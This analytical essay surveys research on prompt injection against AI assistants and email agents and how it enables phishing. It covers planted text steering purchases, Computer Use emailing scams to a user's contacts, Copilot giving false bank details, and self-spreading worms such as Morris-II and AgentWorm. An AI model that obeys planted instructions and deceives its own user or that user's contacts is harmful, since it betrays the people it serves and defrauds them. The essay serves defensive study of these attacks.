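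In a smaller test, the conversation could run for up to five exchanges. Instead of a seller, the outsider was someone who wanted the user to do something such as attend an event or take on unpaid work. The outsider's planted text stayed the same throughout, but the agent could adapt its arguments to the user's objections. Out of 25 tasks, the user agreed to everything in 6 with the planted text and in 2 without it. When the user resisted, the agent's next reply still supported the outsider's goal 31.3% of the time with the text and 20.8% without it. So the agent usually stopped pressing after an objection, but the injection made it more persistent.

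Wang and colleagues did not compare an agent that speaks first with one that waits for a request, so their results don't show whether an unrequested message is more dangerous. An agent that checks Ruth's mail on its own initiative will come across the outsider's email even if she never asks a question that leads to it, which raises *r*, the chance that the agent reads the email, and *s* with it. But Radware argues that its attack is persuasive partly because the user has asked for something and is waiting for the answer. An unrequested message lacks this advantage, so *a*, the chance that she complies, may fall.

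The rise in *s* is more certain than the fall in *a*, because it follows from how such agents work. The fall in *a* depends on how people behave, and the simulated users are a poor guide to that. Playing the same customers with no planted text in TGL, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the seller's product in 1.4% of decisions and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4%. With a difference that large, we can't infer much about Ruth's behavior from either model.

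### Product flaw or ordinary phishing

OpenAI did not accept Radware's report as a vulnerability. On 4 February 2026, Bugcrowd told Radware that the report was "Not Applicable". According to Bugcrowd, OpenAI's reason was that Radware had not shown how its attack differed from other cases in which someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file. Radware replied that in its attack the victim starts the conversation, waits for the answer, and receives the link from a system she already trusts. It added that the assistant can use her current task and other context to make the lure more convincing. Radware says it received no further response in that thread.

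If the attack is classified as a product flaw, the product's maker should fix it, but if it is considered ordinary phishing, most of the defense is left to mail filters and cautious users.

OpenAI's comparison fits the end of Radware's attack, where the user opens a downloaded file and types in her card number. When the planted text is in a document, the comparison also fits the beginning, since the user has to give that document to the assistant. It doesn't fit the middle, where the assistant writes the malicious file itself after reading a document that contains no code and would not harm a person who read it. The comparison fits ChatGPhish even less well, because the user asks for a summary of a web page and sees the false alert in the chat, without opening any file.

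Radware's reply also has a weakness, because it only gives reasons why the deception might succeed more often. A well-timed email from a colleague's hacked account would have the same advantages, and nobody would call that a flaw in the mail program. Radware makes a better argument elsewhere in the same article, which is that the assistant treated text in a document as though the user had requested it. That would be a failure of the product even if no user was deceived.

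One way to test the two positions is to take the AI out of each case and see what remains.

| Case | What remains without the AI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPhish | A web page with odd instructions in it | OpenAI marked the report as a duplicate |
| Gemini and the calendar | An invitation with a strange title | Google added confirmations, stricter link handling and better detection |
| Radware's checkout page | A document or email with odd instructions in it | OpenAI classed the report as not applicable; Microsoft passed it to the product team |
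| WebPromptTrap | An article with hidden text | The developers patched BrowserOS |
| Barracuda's campaign | A working phishing email | Barracuda recommended several layers of defence |

OpenAI's view is strongest for the Barracuda campaign, where the email would be dangerous in any mailbox and the assistant could only add to the danger. In the other cases, the text would deceive hardly anyone on its own, but the product turns it into a message that might.

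A company could still object that it can't treat every successful injection as a new flaw, because nobody knows how to stop a model from ever following planted text. Ahmeti answers this in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* by faulting the display. He assumes that outside text can influence a model, and objects that the chat application then shows a stranger's links and images as though they were the assistant's own. This is a good argument about ChatGPhish, because the display is ordinary software that OpenAI can change. It helps less with a false item in a summary, which may be a plain sentence with no link or image.

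eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the issue does not compromise ChatGPT itself. A flaw that OpenAI did accept suggests why that might matter to the company. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes how Parameter Labs found that a link to shared ChatGPT content could run an attacker's code in the account of a signed-in user who opened it. The code could then read private data or act on the user's behalf. OpenAI closed the hole and paid a $5,000 reward.

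Both that case and Radware's required the user to act, so the difference is probably in what happened after the victim opened the link. The attacker's code escaped a barrier that OpenAI had built to contain it, and he didn't have to convince anyone of anything. In the attacks by Permiso and Radware, no code broke through such a barrier, and an attacker would still have had to deceive the user to get her password.

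That is a workable rule for sorting reports, and it would explain OpenAI's decisions. It isn't the only reasonable one, because Google and the developers of BrowserOS changed their products in response to attacks that also depended on deceiving the user. An attack can also stop working after its report is rejected. OpenAI classed Radware's report as not applicable, but the attack no longer worked on ChatGPT when it was retested.

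## Phishing other people from the user's account

If Ruth's agent can send email, the outsider can use it to deceive Owen as well as Ruth. The message comes from Ruth's real account, so Owen can't detect the deception by checking the sender's address, and he may not think to ask Ruth about it.

### A real account and a real thread

The original email system did not verify senders, so a phisher could put Ruth's address in the "From" field of a message sent from elsewhere. Mail systems now use three standards to counter this. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving system verifies with a key that the domain's owner published. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting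 and Conformance (DMARC) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" field, and lets the owner of the "From" domain say how receiving systems should handle mail that fails.

None of these checks stops the agent's message to Owen, because it leaves through the firm's own mail system with the firm's signature and the right domain in the "From" field. The checks correctly identify the domain that sent the message, but they can't establish who decided what it should say.

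The agent can also reply within an existing conversation. Suppose Ruth and Owen have spent a week discussing a late invoice. If the agent replies to Owen's last email, his mail program shows the reply below the earlier messages, which are all real. The outsider doesn't have to know about the invoice, because the agent can find the conversation.

Customers and friends may be easier targets than Owen. His firm may require him to phone a supplier before he changes its bank details, but a friend who gets a request for money from Ruth's address probably has no such rule. A customer's mail filter may also be less likely to block mail from an address the customer has often written to.

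### What hijacked accounts show

Criminals already send phishing from real accounts after stealing an employee's password, which security researchers call lateral phishing. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. Several of the researchers worked for Barracuda, the email security vendor whose customers supplied the data. They found 1,902 distinct phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts to just over 100,000 recipients. Ten of the 69 organisations they had picked at random had at least one incident in those seven months.

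At least 11% of the hijacked accounts led to the hijacking of another, though each attacker usually wrote to hundreds of people. The median rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the most efficient attacker hijacked one for every 26. Most attackers had no recorded success, so the median must cover only those with at least one. Across the whole dataset, attackers contacted 41,740 colleagues and hijacked 23 new accounts, or about one for every 1,800 contacted.

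The true rate is higher, because Ho and colleagues counted a success only when the victim's account soon sent related phishing of its own, which leaves out victims whose passwords the criminal used in some other way. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will do whatever a colleague's account tells them to do. It also can't show whether using a real account helped, because the researchers had no success rate for the same messages sent by outsiders.

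Most of the messages were also generic. Only 7% of incidents used a topic specific to the organisation or recipient, and only 3 of 180 addressed the recipient by name. The usual lure was a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that the criminals may not have found tailoring worth their time. An agent that can read the thread with Owen can easily tailor a message to him, so one in 1,800 is probably too low for a message about his late invoice. There is no comparable field figure for such messages.

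Recipients replied to phishing emails from 107 of the hijacked accounts, and criminals used 27 of those accounts to assure them that the message was genuine. In 30 accounts, the criminal deleted the phishing emails or the replies within seconds so that the owner wouldn't notice them. An outsider who has only steered Ruth's agent can't send these reassurances or delete emails himself.

| | Criminal inside Ruth's account | Outsider steering Ruth's agent |
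|---|---|---|
| What he holds | Her password or a session token | Nothing |
| Sign-in records | May show an unfamiliar location | Show nothing unusual |
| If Owen asks whether the message is genuine | The criminal can answer | The agent may answer, or Ruth may see the question |
| First remedy | Change the password and end open sessions | Stop the agent and remove the planted text |

Owen's question is therefore more useful in the second case, as long as Ruth sees it before the agent replies. Changing her password wouldn't help much, since the outsider never had it.

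Methods for detecting lateral phishing apply only partly to agents. The researchers built a detector that found 87.3% of the attacks they knew of, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. It relied partly on the number of recipients, because 95% of the hijacked accounts in its training data had written to at least 25 people. An agent that sends one email to Owen wouldn't stand out in that way. The time of day wouldn't help much either, because more than 80% of the lateral phishing went out during the account owner's normal working hours, and an agent that acts when Ruth gives it a task will keep the same hours.

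### Getting an agent to send the message

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text can make an agent send phishing messages to its user's contacts. The researchers, from Columbia University and the University of Maryland, ran the test on Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer, including its web browser.

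The attack began with a Reddit post that an agent might find while researching a purchase. The post directed the agent to a page the researchers controlled. That page presented sending an email as the agent's task and supplied the full text and a description of the recipient, such as the user's mother. The agent then had to find the recipient in the user's Gmail contacts and send the message. In one version, the email said that the user had lost his wallet and phone and asked the recipient to send rent money to a "friend". In the other, it asked for the recipient's credit card details. The researchers ran each version five times, and the agent sent the email every time.

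The attack succeeded in all ten trials, but ten is a small sample. If the true rate were 75%, ten straight successes would still happen about one time in 18. The trials also started from the malicious post, so they don't measure how often an agent would find it. The researchers had put the user's login details in the agent's standing instructions because Computer Use had no way for the user to sign in beforehand. The paper's introduction names a second agent, MultiOn, but MultiOn went offline before the researchers could record success rates for this attack. All ten results therefore come from one early product, Computer Use, and Anthropic has since replaced the models behind it several times.

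A related result helps explain why the attack used two pages. When the researchers tried to steal credit card details, the agent disclosed them in all ten trials that began on Reddit and in none of the ten that began with a direct link to the malicious site. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted Reddit. But the Reddit post also told the agent to complete its task on the malicious site, and the direct link came with no such instruction. The extra instruction could account for some or all of the difference.

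This study shows that a commercial agent could carry out every step between a stranger's web page and a message in the user's name. It provides no estimate of *a*, the chance that a person complies, because no parent received a plea for money. The attacker also wrote the email in advance, so the study did not test the agent's ability to tailor it.

An attacker doesn't need a web page if the agent reads email. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) studies attacks in which a stranger sends one message to the user of a real email agent, and it lists phishing from the user's account as one of the four main risks. The paper argues that blunt commands to take over the agent are a poor test of its vulnerability. Its own attack exploits the way the agent interprets the mailbox.

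In a better-known demonstration, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security vendor Zenity, presented attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Fortune (2024) repeated Wired's phrase that attackers could turn Copilot into an "automated phishing machine". That phrase describes an attack that required an account the criminal had already compromised. Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) lists the attack under "post-compromise" and describes how Copilot helps the intruder send spear phishing to everyone the victim works with, drawing on their earlier exchanges. This is lateral phishing, with Copilot speeding up the writing. Zenity released a tool called LOLCopilot so that companies could test themselves against such attacks.

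Injection alone achieved something different. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), the outsider only had to send an email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation that Copilot would read when the user asked for something such as a summary of her mail. Bargury demonstrated three results:

- Copilot searched for confidential data and leaked it through the wording of a web search.
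- It gave the user false bank details while still citing the genuine file as its source.
- It sent the user to a phishing site.

All three affected Copilot's own user, and none involved an email to anyone else. Bargury noted that a company could add plugins that let Copilot send mail, which an injected instruction could also have used. The second result could also deceive Owen directly if he asked his own Copilot for a supplier's account number.

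Bargury wrote that Microsoft's security controls neither blocked nor detected the attack as of 11 August 2024, and that the company was working with him on fixes. Microsoft has since closed specific attack routes, including the EchoLeak data leak in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, about later research on Copilot, reports that Microsoft now blocks an old trick that got Copilot to reveal its standing instructions by asking for them in German. A summary of that research on the aggregator daily.dev says that Microsoft patched the newly found flaws in early 2026. Those flaws involved data leaks and false memories, so it is unclear whether Bargury's phishing demonstration would still work. According to Embrace The Red, most of the fixes restrict how data can leave Copilot, because that is the only place where limits can realistically be enforced.

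### Messages that spread between agents

If Owen also has an agent, the email from Ruth's agent could include an instruction for it to email Owen's contacts and include the same instruction in those emails. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2023 on a mock email client in which the model could read mail, look through an address book and send messages.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, measured a version of this that they named Morris-II, after an early internet worm. They built an email assistant that stores its user's mail and looks up related messages whenever it drafts a new one. The attacker's email contains instructions for the assistant to copy them into the draft, along with private details from the user's other mail. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can repeat. The worm reaches only the people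 the user chooses to write to. The harm in this version is that those people, not the attacker, receive the private details. The researchers say a worm could instead carry a link to a phishing site, but they didn't test one.

The test used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, a company whose mail became public after its collapse. When the assistant retrieved 20 stored emails per draft, the attack worked in about a fifth of replies and about a fifth of drafts that expanded the user's own text. It worked less often when the user supplied only a subject line, because the assistant was less likely to retrieve the attacker's email. The assistant retrieved that email far more often when it opened with a paragraph about Enron than when it opened with a friendly greeting, so an attacker gains by writing about the target company.

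The copies also survived repeated transmission. In a separate test that assumed the assistant would always find the email, Cohen and colleagues passed it along chains of 20 employees. At the last step, the instructions and the leak still came through almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate had fallen to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Whether such a message spreads depends on two numbers. Suppose each affected agent writes to *n* other people who use agents, and a share *p* of those agents follow the instruction and pass it on. Each affected agent then produces *n* × *p* new ones on average, and the spread grows only if

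*n* × *p* > 1.

Suppose an agent emails 50 people, 10 of whom use agents. Only those 10 count towards *n*. If *p* is 20%, each agent affects two more on average, and the total reaches 63 agents after five rounds. If *p* is only 5%, each agent affects half an agent on average, and the outbreak ends after about two agents in all, counting the first. Limiting the number of recipients lowers *n*, so it can stop an outbreak without making any model more resistant. Growth also slows once the messages start reaching colleagues whose agents already have the instruction.

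A large outbreak can deceive few people. Those 63 agents would send 630 messages, which would compromise about one account at the median success rate for lateral phishing.

At the one-in-five rate found for Morris-II, the number of infected users would grow if each user sent more than five such emails to different people with the same assistant. But the researchers counted every draft as sent, even though each contained the attacker's full instructions and a list of private details, which many people would notice. If users sent only one in ten of these drafts unchanged, the rate would fall from 20% to 2%, and each user would need more than 50 such correspondents. Users have no chance to catch these drafts if an agent sends mail without showing it to anyone.

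Software can also detect the worm because it copies itself. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares the text going into the model with the text coming out. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary emails, which would mean 150 false alarms a day at a firm sending 10,000 emails daily. It wouldn't catch a one-off phishing email to Owen that didn't copy the input text.

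The researchers kept the worm in a laboratory to avoid releasing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread on public email systems.

Later tests give agents more freedom to act. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message gets an agent to edit the instruction file it loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent treats the attacker's text as part of its configuration and adds the worm to its messages in shared channels. No user has to approve a draft, and deleting the original message wouldn't remove the instruction. In one variant, the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker's website each time it starts, so the attacker could switch from spreading the worm to phishing once it had reached enough agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies spread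 across several platforms and finds that an agent's ability to read can be more dangerous than its ability to write. This fits the way injection works, since the attack reaches an agent through text it reads, although the usual concern is who can alter a file.

A false claim can also spread without an instruction to copy it. If Owen's agent puts the outsider's bank details in a report for the finance director, her agent may repeat them as true. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested how agents running a small model, Qwen3-4B, pass on unsupported claims and respond to corrections. The agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when a correction named the later reports that relied on the false one, and 16 when the correction reached the same agents without naming those reports.

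## Why people believe the message: trust in the assistant and access to private history

An attacker gains from steering an agent only if people comply with its messages more readily than with a stranger's. One reason to expect this is that people trust the sender, since Ruth uses her assistant every day and Owen has long dealt with Ruth. Another is that the agent can draw on Ruth's private history and mention things a stranger shouldn't know. Either could work alone. An assistant with no access to Ruth's mail might still mislead her because she trusts it, and a thief with a copy of her mailbox could send Owen a well-informed email from an address he has never seen.

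### An answer the user is waiting for

A phishing email usually arrives unrequested, whereas Ruth's assistant is answering a question she has just asked. She wants to get on with her work, and checking the answer would mean doing the task she delegated. The assistant has also been right about her meetings and mail many times, so she has had little reason to doubt it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in the question people ask themselves, from whether an unexpected email is safe to whether a delegated task is finished.

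Researchers have tested parts of this account by secretly making people's assistants give them bad advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The five tasks included choosing a password and configuring a firewall. For the first three, the chatbot ran on a model that gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, or turning off the screen lock. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. None reported suspecting a deception.

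Some people followed the advice without believing it. From participants' ratings, comments and actions, the researchers counted 11 cases of trust in the bad chatbot and 17 of distrust. One participant doubted the password advice but still combined the name of someone they knew with a pet's name. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but applied them anyway because they had no experience with firewalls. This matters for *a*, the chance that a person complies with the steered agent's message, because *a* depends on what people do, even if they doubt the message. Ruth might find her assistant's warning odd and still confirm her login because she doesn't know how else to keep her access.

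Participants were more sceptical about familiar subjects. Five of the six people the bad chatbot advised about the screen lock distrusted it, but four of the six it advised about antivirus software trusted it. It recommended running two antivirus programs because one might catch what the other missed, which sounded sensible to people who didn't know that the programs can interfere with each other.

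The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would do this at work. The instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice. Participants had no internet access to check that advice, and the laptop was a virtual machine that held none of their own data. With only 15 participants, the exact proportions mean little. The chatbot only gave advice, so nobody had to decide whether to hand over a secret.

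Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied solicitation directly. In their randomised trial, 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign version simply chatted.
- The direct version asked for personal information outright.
- The helpful version dealt with the user's request before asking.
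- The sympathetic version also offered emotional support, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three malicious versions disclosed personal information. Only 24% of people disclosed any when the researchers asked for it on a form in exchange for a more personalised chat.

The sympathetic chatbot collected more information than the benign one but less than the direct and helpful ones. Participants trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and rarely lied to it. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants gave false details: 33 to the direct or helpful version, 4 to the sympathetic one and 3 to the benign one. A phisher might well prefer the sympathetic approach, since he needs a password that works and a user who doesn't report the conversation. Bing Chat took much the same approach in 2023 when it made small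 talk with a supposed journalist to get his name.

The comparison with the benign chatbot is less informative than it looks, because in about 85% of its conversations that chatbot rarely asked for personal information, and people disclose more when asked. The comparison with the form is better evidence that conversation itself leads people to disclose more, but the information was mostly mild, most often age, hobbies and country. Ruth might tell an assistant all of that and still refuse to type her password into a chat. The participants were also paid volunteers in a research study, which may have made the questions seem less risky.

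### Whether people notice a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues ran a larger experiment on whether people notice when an agent has been compromised. They recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, such as ranking job applicants, planning a trip or answering email. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task, and they waited until the end to ask whether anything in its output had seemed unusual.

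Among participants who saw only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe the attack. In the email task, the closest to Ruth's situation, a planted message made the agent reply with private information and delete the evidence. Of those who saw only the notice, 9.3% sensed a problem in this task. A reminder beside each of the agent's answers raised the overall rate to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%.

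Three quarters of participants said beforehand that they were confident of recognising problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest (8.0% against 8.9%). Many participants who saw a reminder or an alert but still missed the attack ended up trusting the agent more, and some explained that the warnings made the system seem well protected.

The paper reports these figures inconsistently. It puts about 100 people in each warning group in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but another table shows that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The percentages for the three groups average only 14%. The percentages may therefore count tasks rather than people, so that a person who noticed one attack out of three contributes one success and two failures. If so, more people noticed an attack than the 8.6% suggests, though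 most still noticed none.

More importantly, a user can miss an attack without trusting the agent. In one task the agent inflated the price of a competitor's ticket, and even a very suspicious user might have missed that without looking up the price. The experiment also had no tasks with an honest agent, so we don't know how many people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong. People who trusted the agent's answers less noticed more attacks (23.2% against 7.0%), but noticing an attack could have lowered their trust. The agent did not ask for a password or a payment in any of the nine tasks.

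Together, the three experiments support a modest version of the claim that people trust their assistants. People often fail to notice that someone has manipulated an assistant, they answer its questions freely when the stakes seem low, and some follow its advice against their own judgement. But no experiment compared how people respond to the same harmful request from an assistant and from a stranger, so they can't show how much larger *a* is than *o*, the chance that a person complies with an outsider's email. They also provide little evidence about Owen, who reads an email from Ruth and may not know that an assistant wrote it.

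### A detail that a stranger should not know

Suppose the outsider wants Owen to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account. Ruth's mail shows which invoice is late and that Owen has promised to pay by Friday, so the request can concern something he is already dealing with. Her calendar shows she will be on a flight on Thursday afternoon, when he can't easily phone her. Her sent messages show she writes to him in short lines without a greeting.

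An outsider could guess some of this, since many firms have a late invoice and many people write short emails. But only a few people know about Owen's promise, so when he sees it in the message, he takes it as a sign that the message is genuine.

How strongly the detail suggests that a request is genuine depends on how often it appears in both genuine and fraudulent requests. Suppose there are 100 genuine requests like this one and 100 fraudulent ones from outsiders. If 50% of the genuine requests mention the promise, and 1% of the fraudulent ones do through a lucky guess or a leak, then 51 requests mention it and 50 of those, or 98%, are genuine.

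Now suppose the fraudsters work through agents that have read the same thread, and their messages mention the promise as often as genuine ones do. Then 50 genuine and 50 fraudulent requests contain it, and the chance that such a request is genuine is 50%, the same as before Owen read the detail. If Owen doesn't know that the fraudsters have changed their method, he will still be 98% sure.

A steered agent might even mention the promise every time to sound convincing. Then 50 genuine and 100 fraudulent requests would contain it, and the detail would be mild evidence of fraud.

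Owen's habit is still reasonable while such attacks are rare. If one fraud in ten comes through an agent that has read the thread and mentions the promise as often as genuine writers do, a request that mentions the promise is genuine 89% of the time. If half of frauds come this way, the figure is 66%. Owen can't tell from his own inbox how common these attacks are, so he would have no warning if a rule that has worked for years stopped working.

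The same calculation shows how the sender and the history combine. In terms of odds, meaning the chance that a message is genuine divided by the chance that it is fraudulent, it says that

odds after reading the detail = odds before × (how often genuine messages contain it ÷ how often frauds do).

The sender affects how likely Owen thinks the request is to be genuine, even before he reads the promise. If he considers 99 in 100 emails from Ruth's account genuine, the odds are already 99 to 1, and the promise can hardly make him more confident. But a new bank account might worry him enough to lower the odds to 1 to 4, a 20% chance that the request is genuine. He believes the promise is 50 times as common in genuine requests, so reading it raises the odds to 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. Private history therefore helps the attacker most when Owen trusts the account in general but doubts this request.

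These numbers are invented, and few people calculate odds while reading email. The example depends only on people treating inside knowledge as a sign of an insider, and they do, as when a caller sounds like your bank because they know your last three transactions.

When the message comes from Ruth's own assistant, an accurate detail shouldn't make her any surer that the request is honest, because she knows the assistant can read her mail. But the assistant can use her mail history to make the request fit her situation. If her mail shows that the purchasing system moved to a new login page last week, the assistant can mention the change when it tells her to sign in again. That explains a request that would otherwise have seemed strange.

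### Tailoring without a leak

An outsider who steers Ruth's agent only has to give it a goal, such as getting Owen to pay into a particular account. The agent picks out the late invoice and the promise and writes to Owen in Ruth's style, without the outsider seeing any of it.

As a result, nothing private has to leave the firm before Owen replies or pays. The agent has read mail it is allowed to read and written to a colleague who already knew about the invoice, so a filter for confidential information going to outsiders would not flag the message. Restrictions on how data can get out, such as most of Microsoft's fixes to Copilot, would not stop it either.

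Two attacks described earlier relied on what the agent knew about the user. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the seller knew nothing about the user and left her agent to find reasons to buy in her notes. Radware's imitation checkout page matched a purchase the attacker couldn't have known about.

One disadvantage of writing through the agent is that the outsider can't check the message before it goes out. The agent may confuse two suppliers with similar names, or mention a problem that Ruth and Owen settled over lunch and never wrote about. A human intruder in Ruth's mailbox could read the draft and correct it. If the agent's message contains a mistake, the outsider's only clue is that Owen doesn't reply, and that may not be enough to tell him something was wrong.

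### What personalisation adds in trials

No published trial seems to have measured how people respond to an injected agent that uses their real private history. Such a trial would need to send the same harmless request through people's assistants and from an outside address, each with and without details from their mail, to separate the effect of the sender from that of the history. The available trials test phishing personalised by outsiders, who have less information than an agent would, most of it from the public web.

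By 2024, language models could research a target and write a personalized phishing email without human help. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and composed an email. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. The click rate was 54% for the tool's emails, 56% when a person helped the tool, 54% for an email by human experts, and 12% for a control email adapted from ordinary spam. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates.

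The large gap between 12% and 54% does not isolate the effect of personal details. The human experts sent everybody in their group the same email, offering a research collaboration that suited students and researchers in general. The tool used each person's projects, interests and collaborators, and did no better. A suitable topic and competent writing may account for most of the gap, or the experts may have written better emails and the tool made up for it with details. With about 25 people per group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the experts' emails and the tool's. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them readier to click.

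Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial as part of a German university's phishing training. They found public information about roughly half of its 7,741 employees. For most of these people, they used language models to turn the information into a short profile and then into an email from an invented contact, typically about a conference or a collaboration. About 10% clicked the link. Without personal details, an email written by a model had a click rate of 3.7%, and one written by a person had a rate of 4.1%.

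The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. But most of the people who received a generic email had no public profile, and such people seem to click less on anything. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with profiles, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the recipient | Clicked a personalised email | Clicked a generic email written by a model | Clicked a generic email written by a person |
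|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three groups with profiles, people clicked personalised emails about one and a half times as often as the generic email written by the model and about twice as often as the one written by a person. These figures are rough because each generic rate for people with profiles comes from only about 100 recipients. The personalised emails were conference invitations, while one generic email concerned a password and the other a staff survey, so some of the remaining difference may come from the appeal of the invitation.

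People with the most detailed profiles clicked least. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models made poorer use of long profiles. Given only a few facts, a model tended to put them straight into the email, but given many, it reworded them, dropped some and wandered off the subject. An agent with years of Ruth's mail has far more material, and might bury Owen's promise under irrelevant details. It might also do better than the models in the study, which were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own computers.

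A human writer did considerably better with the same kind of information. A senior researcher spent up to seven minutes on each of 100 employees, reading five web pages and then writing an email. Of the 99 employees who received one, 24 clicked. This is the trial's best evidence that well-chosen personal details can matter a great deal, but it comes from one skilled author and a small group.

All these people knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. The university also told its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised them. This may not have made much difference, because the researchers report that the filter and the university's other security software flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks. Neither trial measured how many people would have gone on to type in a password after clicking.

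### When a detail is wrong

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used information closer to private history, which an outsider would struggle to find. They had 180 working adults in the United States name their employer, job and duties, along with a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails for each participant at four levels of personalisation, from the employer's name alone to everything the participant had supplied.

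Participants rated the least personalised emails at 56.6 out of 100 for convincingness and the most personalised at 64.3. The share of emails whose link they said they would open rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, mostly when the emails mentioned a coworker and a project. Adding only a name and job title, with or without job duties, made no clear difference to that share. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so the percentages are useful for comparing the emails but are a poor guide to behaviour in a real inbox.

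Emails in which a named person referred to the coworker did best, at 47.3%, compared with 31.0% for emails from a department. But the model chose the senders, and it could mention the coworker only at the highest level of personalisation, so the effect of the name is mixed up with that of the other details. None of the emails pretended to come from the coworker, whereas Ruth's agent would in effect be impersonating her when it writes to Owen from her account.

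In written comments, participants often said an email convinced them because it included a detail that fitted their work, but about a third of the comments on personal details were negative. Personal details can be wrong, a risk that generic emails avoid. One email asked for lesson plans from someone who doesn't write any. Another mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace doesn't have.

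The choice of channel also made emails look suspicious. Of 62 comments on it, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of following a link, and another would have expected a phone call. An agent that has read Ruth's mail and chats has an advantage over an outsider because it can see which matters she and Owen settle by email and which by chat.

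Participants were also wary of what the emails asked them to do. Of their 161 comments on the requested action, 123 were negative, and the things that raised suspicion included passwords and credential checks. Private history may not help an attacker much here. If nobody at Ruth's firm ever asks for a password by message, her mailbox contains no example that would make the request look normal.

Personalisation also affected what participants said they would do with emails they wouldn't click. The share they would report as phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while the share they would simply delete rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, an employee who doesn't fall for a tailored message is less likely to report it, so the security team is less likely to warn the colleague who receives the next one.

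### Changing a mind and passing as genuine

Research on political persuasion suggests that private history may help a phisher less than the discussion above implies. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation added little in large studies of how language models change people's political opinions.

Whether personal details make a message more convincing depends on what the recipient is unsure about. Someone reading an argument about taxes has to decide whether it is a good one. Her job title and her colleague's name have no bearing on that, and who wrote the argument may not matter much either. Owen already pays suppliers as part of his job, so what he needs to decide is whether Ruth sent the request. He treats the mention of his promise to pay by Friday as evidence that she did. Even if a study found that personalisation made messages no better at changing political opinions,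 such details could still help convince a recipient that a message is genuine.

Some phishing does resemble persuasion, though. When Ruth's assistant asks for her password, she may be certain the message comes from the assistant and still need convincing to comply. The political results are more relevant here, as are the comments on credential requests in the study by Francia and colleagues. Personal details might give the assistant a better excuse for asking, but they can't show whether an assistant should have her password.

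Private history therefore probably helps an attacker most with requests that would be routine if genuine, such as a payment or a shared document, where the recipient's only doubt is who is asking. It should help less with requests that would be strange from anyone. This is an inference from studies that each measured something slightly different. It would be worth testing because it implies that Owen's payments are more exposed than Ruth's password.

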